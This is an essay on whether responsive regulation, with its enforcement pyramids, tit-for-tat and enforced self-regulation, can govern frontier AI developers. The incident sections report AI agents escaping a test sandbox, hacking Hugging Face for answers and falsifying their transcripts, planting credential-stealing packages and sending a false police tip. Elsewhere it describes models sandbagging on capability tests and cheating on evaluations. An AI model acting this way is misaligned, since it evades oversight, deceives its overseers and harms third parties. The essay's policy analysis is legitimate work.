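# Does responsive regulation work for frontier AI? Competition, unequal information and catastrophic risk

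## What does responsive regulation assume, and why apply it to frontier AI?

Responsive regulation is a theory of how public agencies should enforce the law against businesses. The agency should start with persuasion, turn to harsher measures if a firm does not cooperate, and ease off once it does. The legal economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Mary Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite, 2015) lists dozens of public bodies that draw on it, including Australia's regulators of civil aviation, nuclear safety and gene technology.

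Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build these systems write their own safety rules, and the law increasingly requires them to publish and follow those rules. This arrangement is recognisably related to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, though quite different from it. Whether their reasoning holds for the AI industry depends on what they assumed.

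### Two pyramids

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, regulators and scholars were deadlocked over whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to. They thought each camp was right about some firms. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Some managers cared only about profit, while others spent heavily to comply even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and explained that it was the law. Starting with punishment insults the conscientious managers and teaches them to resist, but the rest will take advantage of an agency that only ever persuades. The book cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, that 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will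 probably obey as long as the threat against the 5 per cent is credible.

The proposed solution is the enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly harsh sanctions that an agency can use against a single firm. In the book's example, the agency starts with persuasion, which makes up most of its enforcement activity. It can then escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension and, finally, permanent loss of the licence, using each step less often than the one before. Most of these sanctions work by deterrence. Permanent loss of the licence also removes the firm's ability to do harm (incapacitation), and Ayres and Braithwaite want it available for firms that do not respond rationally to penalties.

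Moderate sanctions matter as much as the most severe ones. An agency whose only sanction is revoking a licence cannot credibly threaten to do so over a modest breach, so modest breaches go unpunished. The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid" and suspects it may be worse than having no formal sanctions.

A companion pyramid applies to whole industries, and its steps are styles of regulation instead of punishments. The state begins by letting the industry regulate itself. If companies abuse that freedom, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules that the state approves and can enforce. The third step is regulation by command, with officials deciding when to punish, and the fourth makes punishment automatic. Because escalation would hurt every company, trade associations have a reason to discipline members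 that misbehave.

### Why a firm might cooperate

The formal argument for trying persuasion first comes from a 1984 model by the political scientist John Scholz, which Ayres and Braithwaite adopt. In the model, a firm that emits sulphur can comply in good faith or evade, and the agency can be lenient or punitive. Leniency is a bargain in which the agency overlooks technical violations and the firm, in return, finds cheaper ways of cutting pollution that the rulebook did not foresee. The payoffs for one year are as follows.

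| | Lenient agency | Punitive agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2m; 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4m; 125 tons removed |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1m; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3m; 75 tons removed |

Suppose the two sides meet only once. Evasion saves the firm $1m whatever the agency does: it pays $3m instead of $4m under punitive enforcement, and $1m instead of $2m otherwise. Punitive enforcement removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency punishes, and the firm pays $3m to remove 75 tons when it could have paid $2m to remove 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best individual move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

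Repetition changes the calculation if the agency plays tit-for-tat. It stays lenient until the firm evades, punishes in the next round, and returns to leniency once the firm complies again. Let *w* be the continuation probability: the chance, as the firm sees it, that it will face the same regulator in another round. A firm that always complies expects to pay, in millions of dollars,

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*).

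A firm that always evades pays 1 in the first round and 3 in every later one, which comes to

1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*).

Compliance is cheaper when *w* is greater than one half. Evasion saves the firm $1m once and then costs it an extra $1m in every later round, so it loses money overall if the firm expects more than one further round. The same threshold applies to a firm that alternates between evading and complying. Scholz's figures are illustrative, and the threshold rises with the profit from a single evasion. To respond, the agency also has to see what the firm did in the last round.

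Tit-for-tat also appeals to Ayres and Braithwaite because the regulator does not need to know what kind of firm it faces. A profit-seeker complies because cheating is less profitable over time, and a conscientious firm complies because the regulator treats it with respect. They admit that persuasion will fail with a determined profit-maximiser that the regulator meets only once, such as a customs offender in a foreign country.

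### The evidence from other industries

Much of the theory's empirical background comes from a 1986 study in which Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite classified 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One cluster consisted of "benign big guns", agencies that had very severe powers but mostly relied on persuasion. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, for example, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, yet commentators described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The cluster's core members never or hardly ever used their severe powers, and they hardly ever prosecuted. Ayres and Braithwaite infer that the taller the enforcement pyramid, the more regulation happens at its cooperative base. But they concede that the data could not measure how effective the 96 agencies were, so the study shows that some agencies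 combine severe powers with persuasion, but not that the combination works.

Grabosky and Braithwaite also found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few firms, all in one industry, and when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies. Scholz's model predicts this, because under these conditions a regulator and a firm are more likely to deal with each other again. The theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, predicts it too. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions for healthy cooperation are also the conditions for capture and corruption.

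Their remedy is tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the game as a third player. The group might be a trade union for workplace safety or an environmental organisation for pollution. It receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in the negotiations and can sue or prosecute under the same statute as the regulator. If officials are too lenient with a firm, the group can act against the firm directly or make trouble for the officials. Tripartism has been adopted less widely than the pyramid of sanctions. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that academics and practitioners have largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid, even though gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out. In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite begins with tripartism and treats listening to the parties as more fundamental than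 the pyramid.

Few studies have tested responsive regulation directly. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how firms perceived an agency's moves and counter-moves during an investigation. They found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. They also tested a version of the theory built on restorative justice, which relies more on dialogue and repair than on graded threats, and found clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. A defender can fairly reply that regulators have seldom given tit-for-tat a proper trial, but their difficulty in following the strategy is itself a practical problem.

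The broadest quantitative support comes from *What Works?*, a meta-analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) of ways to deter corporate crime. They calculated 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and sorted them into four groups: law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspection, had a significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent and significant effect on both companies and individuals, and the researchers compare this to the strategy that Braithwaite advocates. The comparison seems reasonable but loose, because a finding that several tools work better than one does not show that an agency should start with persuasion and escalate. The evaluation organisation 3ie also rates its confidence in the review as "low" in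 its evidence map. Ivec and Braithwaite did not evaluate any of the many agencies listed as having adopted the theory, and they warn that it is hard to tell practice from aspiration.

Overall, this evidence moderately supports having a range of sanctions and weakly supports the specific sequence. None of it comes from an industry much like AI.

### Enforced self-regulation and the safety framework

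Enforced self-regulation is the part of the theory closest to current AI policy. Ayres and Braithwaite start by observing that governments cannot inspect enough. Even in nuclear power, they report, American officials monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities each year. A company's own inspectors are often better trained, and they know where to look, but management can ignore them.

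Under the scheme, the government deals with this by requiring each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and public interest groups comment at this stage. The firm pays for an independent compliance group to enforce the rules internally, and government inspectors check that the group is doing its job. If management overrules the group, the head of compliance must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The state can punish breaches of the approved rules as offences. One precedent in the book comes from American coal mining, where operators wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the company's approved plan.

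A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer might test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and promise tighter security and stronger safeguards before release if it does. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, and these had informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York.

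A purely voluntary framework sits at the base of the industry pyramid. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems once they are in use, classes company scaling policies as industry self-regulation, which relies on reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies instead of government. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises voluntary commitments for letting laboratories decide what counts as safe, assess their own compliance and interpret the results.

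A legal duty to publish a framework and follow it goes part of the way toward the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The firm still writes rules to fit its own technology, and the state can treat a breach as an offence. But the duty does not by itself give any public body the power to reject a weak framework, create a compliance officer with a duty to report on management, or give an outside group the regulator's information and a right to take part. The lack of a power to reject frameworks is the most serious omission, because without it a firm can write rules that it could hardly break.

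The book describes an American rule that resembles publish-and-follow laws more closely than the book's own model does. Under the Clean Water Act, companies that handled oil had to prepare plans for preventing spills, and they faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from them. The Environmental Protection Agency issued guidelines for the plans but reviewed a company's plan only after a spill. A professional engineer, rather than the agency, certified that the plan followed good engineering practice. Frontier AI has no settled body of good practice against which an engineer could certify a framework. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that many of the field's safety practices are still at an early stage.

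### The case for the transfer

The best reason to try responsive regulation on frontier AI is that the technology changes so fast. Ayres and Braithwaite argue for persuading before punishing, partly because persuasion is cheaper and punishment leads firms to look for loopholes. They add that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI fits that description about as well as any industry could. Schuett and colleagues draw a similar view from the literature on rules and principles, arguing that specific requirements for AI go out of date quickly and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices.

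The industry's structure also suits responsive regulation. If only a dozen or so companies matter, one specialised agency could deal with each of them repeatedly. The Australian agencies were most cooperative in this setting, but the same evidence suggests that it also makes regulatory capture more likely.

Little work appears to apply responsive regulation or enforced self-regulation to frontier AI by name, including in 2025 and 2026. Most of the existing work covers related approaches. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private governance bodies that the government would license and review, which gives oversight to an intermediary rather than to the firm. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and move towards specific rules over time. Regulation would tighten as regulators learn more, rather than when a firm misbehaves,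 as it does in responsive regulation. They also want regulators and third parties to monitor developers closely from the start, because developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Most objections to using the 1992 theory for AI are therefore general criticisms of the theory, applied to a new case.

For the transfer to succeed, five assumptions have to hold for frontier AI:

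1. The developer and the regulator deal with each other repeatedly, and the developer expects this to continue. On Scholz's figures it must think another round more likely than not.
2. The harm from an early failure is correctable, since an agency that begins with persuasion will sometimes learn that persuasion has failed only after something has gone wrong.
3. The regulator can observe what the developer does well enough to tell cooperation from evasion.
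4. The rules stay stable for long enough that someone can say whether the developer broke them, even though the developer wrote them and may want to change them.
5. The sanction at the top of the pyramid is credible, meaning that developers believe the government would really use it against a leading AI company.

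## Does gradual escalation work when the first failure may be irreversible?

There are two separate objections to starting with persuasion. The first is about incentives, since a firm that expects no further dealings with the regulator has nothing to lose by cheating. The second is that the public may not survive the first failure, or may never be able to repair it. In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) warn against gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible or catastrophic damage, and separately say that it suits only parties who will go on dealing with each other. A firm that expects to deal with the regulator for decades can still cause a disaster by honest mistake, so solving the incentive problem would not remove the risk of irreversible harm.

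### A firm that expects no next round

Tit-for-tat deters through future costs, so in Scholz's example the firm's choice turns on *w*, the chance of another round.

| *w* | Expected cost of always complying | Expected cost of always evading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $10m | $13m |
| 0.5 | $4m | $4m |
| 0.3 | about $2.9m | about $2.3m |

If each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, the firm expects four more rounds on average and loses $3m overall by evading. If that probability falls to 0.3, the firm expects less than half a round more, and evasion becomes profitable.

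Unlike a passing customs offender, a frontier developer will probably face the same officials for years. But *w* matters only because it determines how much later costs count today, and other things can make them count less. Ayres and Braithwaite's extension of Scholz's model uses a discount parameter, which shrinks as a firm cares less about the future. A firm that is 80 per cent sure of another round, but values each dollar in that round at 50 cents, behaves as if *w* were 0.4 and therefore evades.

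A developer might discount the future this steeply if it thinks the next system will decide the race. It expects to pay any later fine easily if it wins, and it may have little business left to punish if it loses, so the threat of punishment next year hardly matters, even though the officials will certainly be back. The belief need not be true to have this effect, and competition also raises the immediate gain from evasion. This argument extends the one-round concession in the 1992 book to a case the book did not discuss. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption among the pressures on deployment decisions, which is some sign that the belief exists. How strongly any developer holds it is unknown.

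Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing everyone a regulator deals with only once would be too expensive, except for the most serious offences. Expense is a weak objection for frontier AI, because there are so few developers and so much is at stake.

### Successive releases as episodes

Developers release models often, so their dealings with regulators do repeat. The political theorist Robert Goodin's model fits this pattern better than an endless game does. As Ayres and Braithwaite describe it, social life is a series of self-contained episodes, each with many moves. Sensible players retaliate within an episode, forgive each other when it ends and remember how the other side played. Nursing-home inspection works roughly this way. Inspectors visit, negotiate a report and an action plan, check progress for a month or two, and then stay away for a year or more.

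A model release could be a similar episode, lasting from the first safety tests until some months after launch. The agency would close the case once the developer had fixed the problem, but a developer that had cut corners on one model would face closer scrutiny on the next. Goodin suggests that even a vindictive player, who answers each offence with several punishments, can do well over a series of such episodes, because opponents learn not to provoke it. Ayres and Braithwaite think vindictiveness would make a government lose its legitimacy. They would rather escalate patiently against one persistent cheat, up to the most severe sanction if necessary, and make sure the rest of the industry knows.

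This seems a good answer for any developer planning its next release, since a bad record will count against it later. It does not work for a developer that thinks only the current release matters. The agency's memory is also less useful than it would be in regulating a nursing home, because officials learn about the firm but not about a new model with new abilities. Ayres and Braithwaite want the agency to give plenty of warning, and time to comply, before each step up the pyramid, but the public bears the risk during that time.

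### What the public risks while the regulator climbs

In the book's example pyramid, four steps come before the first one that stops a firm from operating. Suppose that a developer keeps up a dangerous practice through all four, and that each step brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 2 per cent is an assumption to show the arithmetic, not an estimate. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

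1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent.

Persuasion lowers the total risk from 7.8 per cent to about 3.7 per cent if each step has an even chance of ending the practice before the next begins. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the first step, before the developer has responded to anything. The total also depends almost entirely on the risk assumed for each step. If that were 0.01 per cent, the total without persuasion would be 0.04 per cent.

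Under the pyramid, regulators escalate in response to conduct and need not wait for damage. An agency that catches a developer skipping a test can act before anyone is hurt, provided that the agency can see what happens inside the company. Responding to conduct does not help when a developer cooperates fully but is wrong about its model.

Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* that when regulators are controlling potentially catastrophic risks, escalating step by step may not be feasible, and the right reaction may be to go straight to the higher levels. They also note a reply, drawn from work on the Australian Tax Office, that persuasion should come first where possible because firms comply more willingly with a regulator they think is fair. But a tax office can usually collect late, with interest, so delay does much less harm there than it would in regulating dangerous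 technology. A strict rule also doesn't have to seem unfair. Conscientious managers are insulted when regulators treat them as suspects, and regulators can avoid this by applying the same requirement to every developer in advance.

Nuclear power shows how regulation can combine patience with strictness. After a near meltdown at an American plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Gunningham and Sinclair count among the most effective self-regulatory schemes in the world. It educated, nagged and shamed its members. After five years of frustration with some plants that still did not respond, it turned to the government regulator, which could close them. Five years is a long time to tolerate a badly run reactor, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that nuclear operators need a safety case, a structured argument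 for safety, to build and run a plant at all.

### Releases that nobody can recall

The clearest irreversible act in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can patch, restrict or withdraw the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists recalling a deployed model among the options when its risk remains unacceptable. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, as Bengio and colleagues explain, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. Users can remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

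Even at the top of the enforcement pyramid, revoking the developer's licence may prevent its next model but leaves the last one in circulation. In older product disasters, regulators could recover the product. In 1937 an American drug company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing AI models, recounts how the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons. More than 100 people had died. Congress responded with a 1938 law that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The country was able to contain that failure and learn from it, but nobody could recover a dangerous model in the same way.

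Developers can reduce the danger in advance by releasing a model to gradually larger groups or by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added later. They also warn that open releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount. Stealing a model could have the same result as publishing it, although they knew of no confirmed public case of theft by December 2025.

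### How likely, and how sudden, is a catastrophe?

How much this matters depends on the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who find human extinction through loss of control plausible. Others find it implausible because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The scenarios also differ in how quickly they unfold, and a slow one would leave time for escalation.

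Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, partly because they failed at long autonomous tasks. The length of task they could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR also found that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This weakens one reason for thinking that AI systems cannot yet cause loss of control, though completing longer tasks does not show that they can.

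Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent from the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked an adapted version of the question. Its explanations for the higher figure include a self-selected audience and the change in wording. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent but gives no date.

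Such figures measure opinion, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys suffer from selection effects and that different wordings produce substantially different answers. But experts have also been too cautious about capabilities. In a 2025 survey that the same review cites, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, yet OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

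For a regulator, the most useful of these surveys may be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A loss of $100 billion is terrible but recoverable, so the survey does not show that all 18 risks are irreversible. It does suggest that experts think ordinary precautions would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

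Much of the harm that AI already does is smaller, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. When the model is hosted, its developer can usually correct these errors, so a regulator can reasonably begin with a conversation. Gradual escalation suits these cases well, and the risk of irreversible harm in other cases is not a good reason to abandon it here.

### Refusing a product before sale

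The usual way to prevent irreversible harm is to require permission first. Ayres and Braithwaite's own evidence includes Australia's drug and motor vehicle regulators, which could keep a product off the market after a company had spent a fortune developing it. These agencies were among the "benign big guns", so a regulator can have the power to refuse permission and still work cooperatively with companies.

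*Certified Safe* (2024) shows how this might look for AI. A developer would need authorisation before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments, with full access to the model, before allowing release on stated conditions. The two sides would negotiate a good deal, but if the process failed, the model would stay unreleased. This also eases the incentive problem. Under tit-for-tat, a firm profits before it is penalised, whereas here it has to satisfy the regulator before it can profit from a release, even if it cares little about later penalties.

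Governments could introduce such a system gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests requiring developers to first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments and eventually seek approval. The requirements would tighten as models become more dangerous, without waiting for a developer to misbehave. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would be legally sound in the United States.

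The case against approval is serious, and *Certified Safe* makes much of it despite favouring the idea. It grades twelve obstacles and finds five "deep", meaning that they may prevent the system from working without much more research:

- Developers might use an unapproved model internally, or swap in a different model after approval.
- Nobody can yet write a complete list of what a safe model must satisfy.
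- Reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement are also lacking.
- A threshold based on computing power becomes a worse guide to danger over time.
- The burden of compliance could cost the United States its lead in AI.

Evidence since 2024 has made some of these look worse. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power during use, which a threshold for training can miss. Tests can also mislead regulators. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Something similar may happen with AI even if the developer doesn't cheat. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that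 high scores would lead to restrictions. A regulator could approve a dangerous model in good faith, and that approval might then make everyone else less careful.

These difficulties affect persuasion too, because an agency that cannot say what a safe model looks like will also struggle to tell whether a developer is cooperating. Requiring approval makes the developer wait while a model's safety is uncertain, instead of exposing the public to the risk. This looks worthwhile for publishing the weights of a highly capable model, since a delay is temporary but publication cannot be undone. It is harder to justify for routine updates to a hosted model, which the developer can reverse. Internal use is a difficult case because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research before asking for permission to release it.

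## Can a regulator hold firms to rules that they write, interpret and revise?

A regulator can only escalate if it can tell that a firm has stopped cooperating. For that, it needs evidence of what the firm did and a standard for judging that conduct. In frontier AI, the developer largely controls both, because it holds the records of its models' behaviour and wrote the safety framework that sets out what it must do.

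Baldwin and Black complain that theories of enforcement, including responsive regulation, cover how inspectors and firms settle what counts as a breach, but cover how to detect one in much less detail. In English sea fishing, one of their examples, officials inspect only a small proportion of boats and landings. The quota system therefore relies on crews to report their own catches, and under-reporting is extensive. Auditors concluded that nobody could determine the number of undetected offences. Even when an agency suspects a breach, it may hesitate to escalate until it has enough evidence for a prosecution.

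### How much does a regulator have to see?

Scholz's example assumes that the agency always finds out what the firm did in the last round. Suppose instead that it catches each evasion with probability *p*. After the first round, a firm that always evades pays $3m if the agency caught it last time and $1m if not, which averages 1 + 2*p*. Its expected total cost, in millions of dollars, is

1 + *w*(1 + 2*p*) / (1 − *w*).

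Always complying still costs 2 / (1 − *w*), so compliance is cheaper only when

*p* × *w* > ½.

If *w* is 0.8, the agency has to catch more than 62.5 per cent of evasions. If it catches half or fewer, tit-for-tat cannot deter the firm, however long the two expect to deal with each other. Harsher penalties can compensate for poor detection. With *w* still at 0.8 and a detection rate of 10 per cent, getting caught would have to cost the firm over $12.5m extra, compared with $2m in Scholz's example. The figures are only illustrative, but the agency still has to detect evasion even when it expects a long relationship with the firm.

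### What developers can see and officials cannot

A firm knows more than its regulator about its systems, their risks and its own conduct. In frontier AI, this information asymmetry is probably widest for models that a company uses internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. But the developer decides what to assess. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a developer can therefore limit what officials learn by investigating less thoroughly.

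Test results are easier to share but hard to interpret. An official needs to know how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, which safeguards it had switched off and how well it had isolated the model. Models can also distort the results. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Sometimes the developer doesn't understand what happened either. In Scholz's model the firm chooses to comply or evade, and knows which it chose, but an AI agent can do something that no employee ordered or noticed. Such an event doesn't show that the developer is uncooperative, so a regulator that treated every one as evasion would punish developers for bad luck. The regulator has to look at how carefully the developer prepared and how it behaved afterwards, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files.

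### The incidents of July and October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts.

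American state law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to anyone. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the same four categories of reportable incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met all these conditions. They also object that officials would often need the report to find out whether the conditions were met.

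OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but its definition was written for finished products and may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but they do not bind companies or courts. The Act also exempts research, testing and development, and lawmakers and lawyers are debating how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test (MLex, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch think the case came under the Act mainly because OpenAI had released one of the two models on 9 July. An incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

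A less visible incident did go unreported. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, an online software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers revealed the incident, and in September the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

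So OpenAI reported the attack its victim had already made public, but not the one outsiders had yet to expose. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI may simply have read "serious" narrowly. But a regulator that hears mainly about conspicuous incidents will misjudge which developers are cooperating.

Even an honest developer can report only the incidents it notices. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, but a duty to report could not have helped before Anthropic noticed the problem. Finding such incidents takes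 work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scale of one search. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid reporting by failing to look for them.

Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A tit-for-tat regulator that escalates whenever it receives bad news would teach developers to withhold it. Bastians and Herbosch suggest borrowing from aviation, which protects people who report incidents from sanctions, or at least promising lighter treatment to developers that report everything. This suits responsive regulation well, since candour is a form of cooperation. But the protection should cover only the act of reporting and honest mistakes, or a reckless developer could escape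 punishment by confessing.

The AI Office has at least begun to escalate. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by Euronews, says that the office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The office had held enforcement powers only since August. Moving from volunteered documents to information requests resembles the first steps of an enforcement pyramid, although the events in question had happened in the summer.

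### When the developer changes the standard

Better evidence would help only if the standard did not change. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

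Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience, kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. It was more open about competition elsewhere, in a statement quoted by Firstpost that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic argues in the policy itself that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The new version also provides for published risk reports and external review.

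In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. He notes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, argues that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable up to a point, because one developer pausing alone might achieve little. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped this one as competition increased that disadvantage. The argument is also a better case for governments to bind every developer than for letting each developer release itself. For a regulator enforcing the framework, the result is the same whether or not the reasons were good. Until 24 February, continuing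 to train a model without adequate safeguards would have broken Anthropic's promise, and since then it would not.

OpenAI wrote a more limited escape clause into its framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, among other points. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

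A developer can also divide its promises between documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI 2026), while its older framework still includes practices that go beyond the law. The new framework covers released models but only some internal uses. Dividing promises this way could leave regulators unable to enforce the more ambitious ones, although there are good reasons to write a clear document for regulators.

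### Can anyone reject a change?

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a large developer to review its framework every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also relies on annual review and publication of material changes. Neither law lets officials reject a change.

The EU goes further, though indirectly. Its 2025 Code of Practice asks signatories to send the AI Office any framework update within five business days and to record what changed and why. Signing is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press reports that Meta declined. The office does not approve updates in advance. But the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply whatever a framework says, and the Commission can ultimately order a model's removal from the market. The Commission can therefore act against a developer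 whose framework has become too weak if it can show that the developer is not meeting those duties.

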